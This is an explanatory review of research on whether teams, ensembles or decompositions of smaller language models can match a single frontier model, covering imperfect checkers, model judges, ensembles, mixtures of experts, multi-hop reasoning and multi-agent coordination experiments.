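On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. The team lacked a way to tell which one it was. A checker that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one would solve this, and the right answer would no longer have to be common. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

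1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 459 attempts. A majority vote among those attempts could easily choose a popular wrong answer. Some tasks come close to having a perfect checker. For example, a program can check every step of a formal proof, and anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it.

Even a perfect checker cannot help if no attempt succeeds. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed published answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B to 128 mathematics problems. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them, but they solved only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Mixing in Google's Gemma 7B added only 1.6 percentage points, because it mostly failed on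 the same problems. If the two models' failures had been independent, the gain would have been about five points.

### What an imperfect checker does

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) drew attention to this problem when repeated sampling seemed able to improve results almost indefinitely. Its main example was software tests, which a faulty program can pass.

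Iyengar turned this into an exact formula. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability tp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random among the accepted answers, its chance of success after N attempts is

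(tp / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so success can never exceed tp/s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

This ceiling is low when right answers are rare. If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 95% when half of all attempts are right. It falls to 17% when one attempt in a hundred is right, because most of the accepted answers are then wrong. Raising it from 17% to 99% would require a checker that accepts only about one in 10,000 wrong answers. A team of weak models therefore needs the most accurate checkers on the tasks that are hardest for it.

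In Iyengar's data, the gap between producing and recognising a right answer was very large. With up to 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama 3 8B produced at least one right answer to 98% of the mathematics problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer only about 43% of the time.

A checker's error rate also depends on whose work it checks. Iyengar compared programs by 17 models on a standard set of coding problems, and used stricter tests to find out which programs were correct. On average, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. With few exceptions, the stronger the model, the more often its wrong programs passed. For reward models, which give each answer a score, the effect disappeared once Iyengar adjusted the passing score for each model. Pass/fail tests have no such score to adjust.

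### Checking with other models

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask another model to judge it. Shared mistakes are a problem here too. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after correcting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

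Adding judges raises the ceiling if it multiplies the acceptance of right answers by more than it multiplies the acceptance of wrong ones. Otherwise the ceiling falls or stays the same. Iyengar tested this with eight model judges, comparing one judgement per answer with the majority of nine. On a set of mathematics problems, using the majority raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final success rate hardly changed. A third of all the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the extra judgements mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the acceptance of wrong answers fell by a quarter, and success rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

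Combining many weak checkers into one score can work better, but not on every task. Iyengar tested Weaver, a method that combines the verdicts of model judges with the scores of reward models. On the mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judgement per answer.

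A checker can lower the success rate when there is only one attempt. On a test of repairing real software, an agent fixed 32.5% of the problems without a checker. When a model judge had to approve each repair, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt.

Iyengar's remedy is to measure the error rates first, on a small sample of tasks with known answers, and then decide how many attempts and judgements to use. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. The method needs similar tasks with known answers. For problems that only a frontier model can solve, those answers may have to come from the frontier model itself.

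## Experiments on networks trained to test the question

To find out how much capability is lost through splitting alone, researchers have trained their own networks, usually small ones, and varied only their number, width or training examples. The theorems can't show this because they concern what networks could compute with ideal parameters, and most of the voting studies can't because they used finished models that differ in many ways at once.

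### Several small networks against one large one

A developer with room for 1.2 billion parameters could train one network of that size, or four networks of 300 million parameters and average their predictions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) compared these options given a fixed supply of 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computation. They measured loss, the average of −log p over unseen text, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A loss of L corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e^L equally likely tokens.

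With so little text, a network has to reread the same tokens many times, and it starts to memorise them. Under standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. Kim and colleagues corrected this with weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, at up to 30 times the usual strength. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

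0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43.

On this estimate, no single network trained this way gets below 3.43, however large it is. Ensembles can.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard settings | 3.75 | 43 |
| One network of unlimited size, strong weight decay | 3.43 | 31 |
| Unlimited number of 300M networks, settings best for one network | 3.34 | 28 |
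| Unlimited number of 300M networks, settings best for a large ensemble | 3.27 | 26 |
| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 24 |

Three of the 300M networks were enough to beat the limit for a single network, but 150M networks were too small, because even an unlimited number of them would end up above 3.43. All the limits are extrapolations from networks of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

The best settings for a large ensemble train each member for longer and with less weight decay, so each one overfits more. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why this can help. Let S be the expected squared error of one network, and C the expected product of the errors of two networks trained on the same data. The average of E networks then has an expected squared error of

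C + (S − C)/E.

In their simplified model, C stays bounded during long training while S keeps growing, so averaging removes most of the damage from overfitting. In their tests of real language models on 100 million tokens, four networks beat one network of twice the width by 0.16 when the product of parameters and training tokens was the same for both.

A single small network can keep most of an ensemble's advantage. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300M networks write new text, then trained a fresh 300M network on a mixture of that text and the original, a step called distillation. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, the new network 3.36, and the best 300M network trained directly 3.57, so the new network kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. A single small network could therefore represent nearly everything the eight had learned, but ordinary training on the original text had not found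 the right parameters. When a single 300M network wrote the text instead, the new network reached 3.43, so two-thirds of the improvement from distillation did not require an ensemble.

Ensembling also improved an existing model's results in mathematics. Kim and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on four billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8% on three tests, and eight copies together averaged 40.6%. A single model trained on the full set averaged 39.2%.

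These results apply when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) estimated that, with U tokens of text, a second network becomes the best use of computation at about 14,000·U^1.9 arithmetic operations. For 100 million tokens, that threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations, some 7,000 times the 3 × 10^15 needed to train one network on those tokens once at the customary 20 tokens per parameter. Above the threshold, Baron and colleagues recommend using most of any extra computation to add networks to the ensemble, because larger networks overfit sooner while additional ones reduce overfitting.

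Under more ordinary conditions, a single large network usually has a lower loss than an ensemble of smaller ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared pairs and trios of networks with one network that had the same total number of parameters or training computation. Most of the ensembles had the higher loss, but the gap generally narrowed as the networks grew. Averaging can remove only the errors on which an ensemble's members disagree. In the paper's fits, making the members ten times larger reduces these removable errors by 17% to 37% and the errors they share by 32% to 53%. Removable errors therefore make up a growing proportion of the total, and if both trends continue, ensembles will eventually overtake single networks of the same total size. Some already do on specialised material that was rare in their training text,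 such as chess games and written music.

Theory had suggested that this would never happen. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) covers networks whose hidden units are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the final sum. It proves that dividing a given number of these units among several networks cannot beat one network with the right penalty on its weights. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) found that ordinary neural networks behaved similarly, with ensembles doing about as well as single networks of the same total size. Kim and colleagues' results show that the theorem does not carry over to language models trained on scarce text, whose hidden units change during training.

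Training an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member needs its own training run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried sharing the first part of the run and separating the members later. According to their fitted formula, members separated halfway through disagree about 63% less than independent members would. Small add-on modules trained on top of one nearly finished network disagreed even less. A team made of variants of one base model should therefore get little of the benefit in the table above.

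### Many specialists against one wide network

A dense network uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts passes each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so only a small share of its parameters is active at a time. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) asked which abilities grow with the total number of parameters and which grow with the number active per token.

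The first problem was about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Given a list of the lines, the network must decide whether two points have a common neighbour. A one-layer dense transformer can do this if its width equals the number of points. In a mixture of experts, the router and the experts act only after attention has compressed the whole list into one vector, and they cannot recover anything lost in the compression. A communication argument proves that the vector's width must be almost equal to the number of points, however many experts follow.

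Dividing a dense network's parameters among 64 experts makes each expert an eighth as wide as the original network, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width. Jelassi and colleagues prove that once the number of experts exceeds roughly (log N)², where N is the length of the input, the mixture is too narrow for the task, while a dense network with the same total number of parameters can still do it. The result holds for one layer and ignores constant factors.

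Memorising is different because a mixture can do it with fewer active parameters. To store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n examples, both kinds of network need about n parameters in total, but a mixture of width m needs only about √(nm) active ones. For a million examples and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 12-layer networks on both kinds of task. On invented telephone books of up to three million entries, mixtures stored about as many numbers as dense networks of the same total size, although each token used only two of up to 64 experts. A mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense network with ten times as many. On finding the shortest path through a graph of 50 points, adding experts helped little, while widening a dense network helped consistently.

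Larger networks trained on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text showed the same pattern. Scores on factual questions followed the total number of parameters, while scores on common sense and mathematics depended more on the number of active parameters.

Later tests qualify the conclusion. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained networks with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept improving answers to trivia questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it helped up to a point and then worsened results, even though the loss on the training text continued to fall. Programming tests showed a similar pattern. Neither further training by trial and error nor a majority vote over 128 answers removed the decline.

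The likely cause is a shortage of training data. Each added expert leaves fewer training tokens for the others, and Nakamura and colleagues found that mathematics scores peaked near 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all the experts. For their corpus, that ratio gives a network of about six billion parameters. They expect that more data could make larger numbers of experts worthwhile for reasoning too. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports a similar effect in very small networks with ten million active parameters, where mixtures did worse than dense networks after 200 million tokens but better after four billion.

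*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) found that a carefully designed mixture can beat a dense network with the same total number of parameters and the same training computation. The mixture uses less computation per token, so it can process more tokens for the same total computation.

The width theorem still holds, but it covers only one layer. In real networks, the weakness of experts at reasoning seems to come partly from how much text the networks were trained on. But even at the same number of training tokens per parameter, Nakamura and colleagues got better mathematics results from networks that used more experts for each token. Extra experts that a token is not sent to add storage but no computation. A team of language models can compensate by writing more steps, but these experiments did not vary the number of steps. The team also faces a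 harder problem than a mixture does, because a mixture's experts train together and exchange long vectors at every layer.

### How many facts a parameter stores

The telephone-book experiment suggests that a store of facts can be split with almost no loss, but the pieces together still need enough parameters to hold all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much networks can store by training them on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of a country. Fully trained networks stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up only eight bits of memory. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

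Other measurements are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses the relation in reverse to estimate a model's size from the facts it can recall, cites Morris and others' figure of about 3.6 bits. It also cites an estimate by Lu and others that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, after training on them 100 times.

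These figures set a minimum size for any team of models that can't look facts up. A trillion-parameter model that used its full capacity at two bits per parameter would store two trillion bits of facts. An eight-billion-parameter model can store 16 billion bits, so a team would need 125 of them to hold the same facts, even if no fact were stored twice. In practice their contents would overlap, because every model needs the language and many common facts. If that shared knowledge took up half of each model's capacity, the team would need 249 models. Adding copies of one model doesn't help, because they all store the same facts. A team that can look facts up in documents could be smaller, but a single model can use documents too.

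### Combining facts in one pass

Storing facts in different places is useful only if the system can combine them. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that transformers got steadily worse at arithmetic with long numbers and at dynamic programming as the problems became more complex. Models that write down their steps can now get through far longer computations, such as a million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle. It is harder to measure how much a model can combine in a single pass, without writing down steps, because when a model answers a two-hop question correctly, the answer may have been in its training data.

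In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243 chains, which were used for testing, the training data included only the separate facts.

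The models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote down the spouse's name before answering. They did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Where a model stores the facts does not seem to explain the failure. A model that stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage would find Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But if the facts were spread across layers at random, about half of the chains should still work. Balesni and colleagues also trained the facts into the right layers in the right order, which made no difference. An extra training signal that rewarded the model for representing the name "Hay" about a third of the way through its layers did not help either.

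They suspect that the model represents "Hay" differently when it is an answer than when it is the subject of a question. Writing the name down solves this, because the next pass takes it as ordinary input.

Composition worked to some extent in other conditions. Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also rose, to about 20%, when only one fact was invented and the model had learned the other, such as who created a programming language, in its original training. The models knew this second fact in about 65% of cases, so they still failed on most of the questions for which they knew both facts.

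Fine-tuning might be an unfair test because it adds facts to an already trained model. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) therefore also controlled the original training in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. Their models could recall 97% of the single facts but failed to combine them. The researchers then tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text. Models learned to answer new combined questions about people who appeared in those combined facts, but never about people who appeared only in single facts.

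The proportion of each kind of text matters too. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models to follow chains of relationships between people, on a mixture of single facts and worked multi-hop examples. Each test question depended on at least one fact missing from the worked examples. Models trained on a mixture always did better than models trained on either kind of text alone, and four-hop questions needed a larger share of single facts than questions with fewer hops.

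For facts that models learned from ordinary text, results have improved quickly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt uses questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He chose them so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
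| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two newer models reached their figures with the help of filler numbers. There is a small chance that Gemini 3 Pro's figures are much too high, because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. He counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it, but some reasoning may have gone unreported. Subramani roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra has since reached four to five hops.

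In another test, Greenblatt put a table of all the relevant facts for each hop in the prompt, so the model could match words instead of recalling facts. With the prompt repeated several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than three-quarters of the four-hop ones. It therefore has enough layers for four lookups in a row. But in one pass it often cannot recall a fact from its own parameters and then use that fact to recall another.

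Here, trained networks clearly fall short of what the theorems allow. A network with dozens of layers has room for many more than three lookups, but Yao and colleagues found that the training data needed to learn them grows exponentially with the number of hops. Splitting repairs this weakness, because no piece has to combine two facts in one pass. Pieces trained separately on separate facts lose nothing here, provided that they pass on the name in words and that some part of the system can determine which question comes next. A single model that writes down its steps gets the same benefit.

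### Learning from the steps in between

Written steps can also make a task learnable. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) shows this for a hidden-parity problem. The input has d bits, and the answer is 1 if a particular d/2 of them contain an odd number of 1s. The network is trained on inputs and answers, with no labels showing which bits count.

This is hard because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. Suppose 50 of 100 bits count and a network has found 49 of them. Its answers on random inputs are still right only half the time, because the missing bit flips the result in half of all cases. The error therefore gives no indication that the network is close, and there are about 10^29 possible sets of 50 bits. The paper proves that the error stays near one half unless the number of training updates grows exponentially with d.

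The training data can also include a running result. The first step gives the parity of two of the relevant bits, the next adds a third, and so on. The first step has only 4,950 possible pairs, and each later step has at most 98 candidates for the new bit, for a total of fewer than 9,000 possibilities to check. The paper proves that with these intermediate labels, a simple network reaches any desired accuracy in a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d.

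A small two-layer network can compute the parity of any chosen set of bits, so network size was not the obstacle. Similarly, in the distillation experiment, a 300M network was large enough to represent what the ensemble had learned but did not learn it on its own. Both results suggest that some of the apparent need for a larger model is a need for better training examples. But to write the labels for the parity problem, a person must already know which 50 bits count.

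Later experiments tested whether a model can learn from written steps and then do without them. Balesni and colleagues describe two. Deng and others removed the written steps of arithmetic problems a few at a time during training, until the model needed only a small fraction of them. Pfau and others trained models to use meaningless filler tokens in place of steps, which was difficult and worked only when the training data also included examples with real steps. Balesni and colleagues add that arithmetic may be a favourable case, because a network can do parts of it in parallel, whereas the lookups in a chain of facts have to happen one after another.

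## Experiments with teams of language models

Experiments with finished language models come closest to the practical question of whether several cheap models can replace an expensive one. Their results are easy to misread, because the team often has advantages that the expensive model lacks. A fair comparison needs four controls:

- Both sides use the same total number of tokens. A team that writes ten times as much text may win through extra work alone.
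- Both sides run inside the same program. Many teams have a program that keeps their notes, runs their code and asks for another attempt after a failure, and a frontier model would probably benefit from it too.
- The experiment states who wrote the decomposition. A person or a frontier model may have done the hardest part of the task before the weaker models started.
- The benchmark has room at the top. If the frontier model already solves nearly every problem, a tie is weak evidence about harder ones.

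### A small model with a ledger

In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) got a model with 27 billion parameters to match Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, on the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Six of the seven researchers work at a company called Persis Capital.

In the baseline, a single call read the problem and wrote a program. In the other version, a series of calls to the same model shared a ledger, a set of files with the problem, a plan, notes and the current solution. The series ran as follows:

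1. A manager call writes a short strategy and three to six tasks.
2. A worker call adds possible approaches and pitfalls to the notes, without writing a solution.
3. The manager updates the task list and picks one task.
4. A new worker does that task and rewrites the solution and the notes.
5. If the problem has public examples in a suitable format, as 73 of the 100 do, the surrounding program runs the solution on them and reports any failure to the manager.
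6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times, until the manager declares the problem solved.

Each call starts with an empty context and sees only its instructions and the ledger's contents. The calls run one at a time, and workers never exchange messages. GVS5H stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", but the system has no team of five. In the results, five is the number of times the researchers repeated each test. Qwen3.8-27B, the 27-billion-parameter model, averaged between six and seven calls per problem.

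The table gives average scores, and the tokens each model wrote in one run through all 100 problems.

| Model | Score, single call | Score with manager | Tokens, single call | Tokens with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | 7.4 million | 18.6 million |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | 5.8 million | 11.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | 2.9 million | 12.5 million |
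| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | 0.3 million | 0.8 million |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.3 million | 1.1 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | not tested | 1.2 million | not tested |

With the method, the cheap model Qwen3.8-27B gained 25.6 points and finished two points above Fable 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.6-Luna, another cheap model, also improved but still finished 9.2 points behind Fable 5.

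With a manager, Qwen3.8-27B wrote more than 15 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Its tokens were so much cheaper that a run cost about $48, compared with $61 for Fable 5, but the saving would disappear if Qwen's price were 28% higher. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token, cost less than $6 per run. However, price is a poor measure of computation, and Anthropic has not disclosed Fable 5's size, so we can't tell from these figures whether the Qwen runs or the Fable 5 runs used more computation.

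Some of Qwen3.8-27B's gain came from avoiding runaway reasoning. Of its 500 single calls, 150 reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, and 35 produced no program. But excluding those 35 raises the single-call score only to 71.8%, and a limit of 250,000 tokens raised it only to 70.0%. Even with the higher limit, eight calls became unstable and used up all their tokens without producing a program, including one that repeated the same phrase 7,743 times.

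The manager version also received test results, which the single call did not. Gao and colleagues did not try the obvious alternative of using the same number of tokens for independent attempts and choosing among them with the public examples. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the ledger from the effects of extra tokens and feedback.

The researchers did not run Fable 5 with a manager because it would have cost too much. An earlier version of the method, without test results, raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 88% to 95% in a single run, so Fable 5 might well have improved too. The manager did not help Kimi-K3, an open model with about 2.8 trillion parameters, which scored 86% with and without it. Qwen3.6-35B with its reasoning switched off did worse with the manager, falling from 35% to 27%.

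The ranking depends on two corrections to the benchmark's grading. The standard grader mishandled one common way of reading input, and on four problems it accepted only one of several valid answers. Before the corrections, Fable 5 scored 87.4% and Qwen3.8-27B with a manager scored 84.4%. The corrections look justified because they apply the rules of the original contests, but the resulting two-point lead is small compared with how much they changed the scores.

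The experiment does well on the third control, because each model wrote its own plans from a short generic prompt. On one problem, Qwen3.8-27B, working in a single call, found the right restatement of the task but then used up 250,000 tokens checking special cases. With a manager, the same model wrote the restatement into its plan and solved the problem in all five runs. It was already large enough to solve that problem, but its work needed to be better organised.

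### When ordinary code takes over

A decomposition can also give part of the task to ordinary code. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tested this in an editor for 3D scenes. Given a request such as "make the left wheel red", the system has to find the right part, choose an operation and extract the values that operation needs. It must also split requests that contain several operations and name unlabeled parts.

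Gowda tested nine models on 88 items. The smallest was a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with about 0.5 billion parameters, and the strongest included Claude Fable 5.1. In the baseline, each model did the whole task, with the valid parts and operations listed in its prompt. Then a host program took over finding parts, choosing operations and splitting requests wherever the wording was unambiguous.

| Task | 0.5B model alone | 0.5B model with host | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with host |
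|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Splitting requests | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Extracting values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Naming unlabelled parts | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The first two rows became equal because the host program did almost all of the work there. It found the parts in 31 of 32 operations and chose the operation in 31 of 32. Any two models that pass on the same program's answers will get the same score and share its mistakes. Fable 5.1 chose the right operation every time on its own, but only 86% of the time with the host.

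The row for extracting values is more informative, because the models still extracted the values themselves. Once the host had fixed the part and the operation, the gap between the two models shrank from 27 points to 5. The narrower question therefore helped the small model, which also became much faster, writing an average of 26 tokens per answer instead of 1,385.

The programmer who wrote the host and whoever labelled the objects in the scene supplied most of the missing ability. Gowda acknowledges this, and notes that the only task the host could not take over was producing those labels. Scores on that task generally rose with model size, from 67% to 100%, but the test had only nine naming items, so the whole difference comes from three answers. The study also covers only one kind of software, so it shows that the approach can work but not how many tasks allow it.

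### A frontier model writes the plan

In *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a frontier model turns a written policy into a program that checks records against it. Under one of the four test policies, a customer support agent should escalate a conversation if the user has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times. The program asks a small model narrow questions, such as whether two messages raise the same problem, and uses ordinary code to count and combine the answers.

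Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs. It began with the whole policy as a single question and spent up to eight rounds reviewing errors and revising the questions and the code. Other calls to the same model generated difficult cases that the current program would probably get wrong. Throughout, a weak model answered the questions, so Opus had to keep splitting any question the weak model could not handle, and the weakest models ended up with the most questions.

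OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 53% on average across the four tasks with the full policy in its prompt, and 83% with SCOPE. Mazza and Levi also compared it with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three models they used to answer the questions. The stronger model led by 26 points when both had automatically improved prompts but no decomposition, and by 9 points with SCOPE. On one task, the search run for Gemini 3.5 Flash ended with a single question, so splitting gave no benefit.

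The programs written for GPT-5.4 nano also worked with other models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 86% when it ran them with its reasoning switched off, compared with 88.5% for GPT-5.5 when it read the whole policy and reasoned at length. The decomposition made answers more consistent too. On a task with several labels per item, GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once in five runs on 37% of the items, compared with 5–7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and one other open model running the program.

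SCOPE still needs a frontier model, but only to write the program. This works well for a check that a company runs millions of times, because the cost of writing the program is spread over all those runs. It saves nothing on a problem that only needs solving once. Mazza and Levi did not let GPT-5.5 run the finished programs, so their results don't show whether it would have stayed ahead with the same help.

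### Strong planners or strong workers

A developer with only one strong model for a team can have it plan the steps or carry them out. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested every planner-worker pairing of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A larger worker raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did.

Planners still needed some minimum ability. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters often failed to write a plan in the required format, while versions trained to reason did better. Strong planners may have added little only because competition problems tend to have familiar solution methods. The experiment used models that are now old and small, and its results don't show which kind of model should plan an investigation that nobody has done before.

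Liu and colleagues also compared ways of decomposing tasks with GPT-4o mini, an older small model from OpenAI. On a writing task that required answers to five trivia questions, switching from a chain of thought in a single call to planning subtasks that could run in parallel raised the score from 49.6 to 64.3. On school mathematics, the same switch lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 90.8%. Across all the tests, this kind of planning used about four times as many tokens as methods that reason within one call.

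### Tasks that suit a team and tasks that do not

In a larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked at how a task's structure affects what a team can gain. They compared a single agent (a model that uses tools and reacts to their results) with four kinds of team built from the same model. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both.

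The researchers tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements, using model families from three companies. They gave single agents and teams the same limit on total reasoning steps, so each team member had fewer steps. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the worst and best kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
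| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. This arrangement raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

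The Minecraft tasks require a series of actions that depend on one another. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents used up steps they needed for the work. A team with a larger budget might have lost less, but it would have cost more to run.

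The paper reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times with independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' runs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents, for example, failed 63.0% of tasks on average, compared with 53.4% for a single agent.

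Even this increase is not a general result about independent copies, because the independent teams did not vote and the program that joined their outputs did not compare them. Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the results, and error amplification did not significantly predict success after they controlled for other properties of the teams.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Above that level, a team has fewer failures to correct but still has the overhead of coordination. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of checks on two benchmarks, but calls it a practical rule rather than a universal principle. Office work is a partial exception,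 since one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

This pattern suggests that teamwork could narrow the gap between weak and strong models on a given task, because weaker models have more to gain. But the study compares each team only with a single agent based on the same model, so it does not test whether a team of weak models can match a frontier model.

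### How much time a team can save

Teams can also save time, but only on work that its members can do in parallel. A formula called Amdahl's law gives the upper limit. If a share p of the work can be divided evenly among s workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the team is faster than one worker by a factor of at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 minutes, and 90 minutes of that work can be divided among several workers. Five workers finish the divisible part in 18 minutes, and the remaining 10 minutes bring the total to 28, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast as one worker. No team could be more than ten times as fast, because the job would still take at least 10 minutes.

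The law assumes that coordination takes no time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how close real teams come to this limit. Each job had 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on earlier ones. The teams had one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams saved the most time on jobs with few dependencies and hardly any on jobs with many, as the law predicts. Even on the most parallel jobs, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 stayed clearly below the limit. Across all jobs, the median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent.

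When the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves, the median speedup fell to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. But faster agents spent less time waiting, because they could take over tasks from slower ones.

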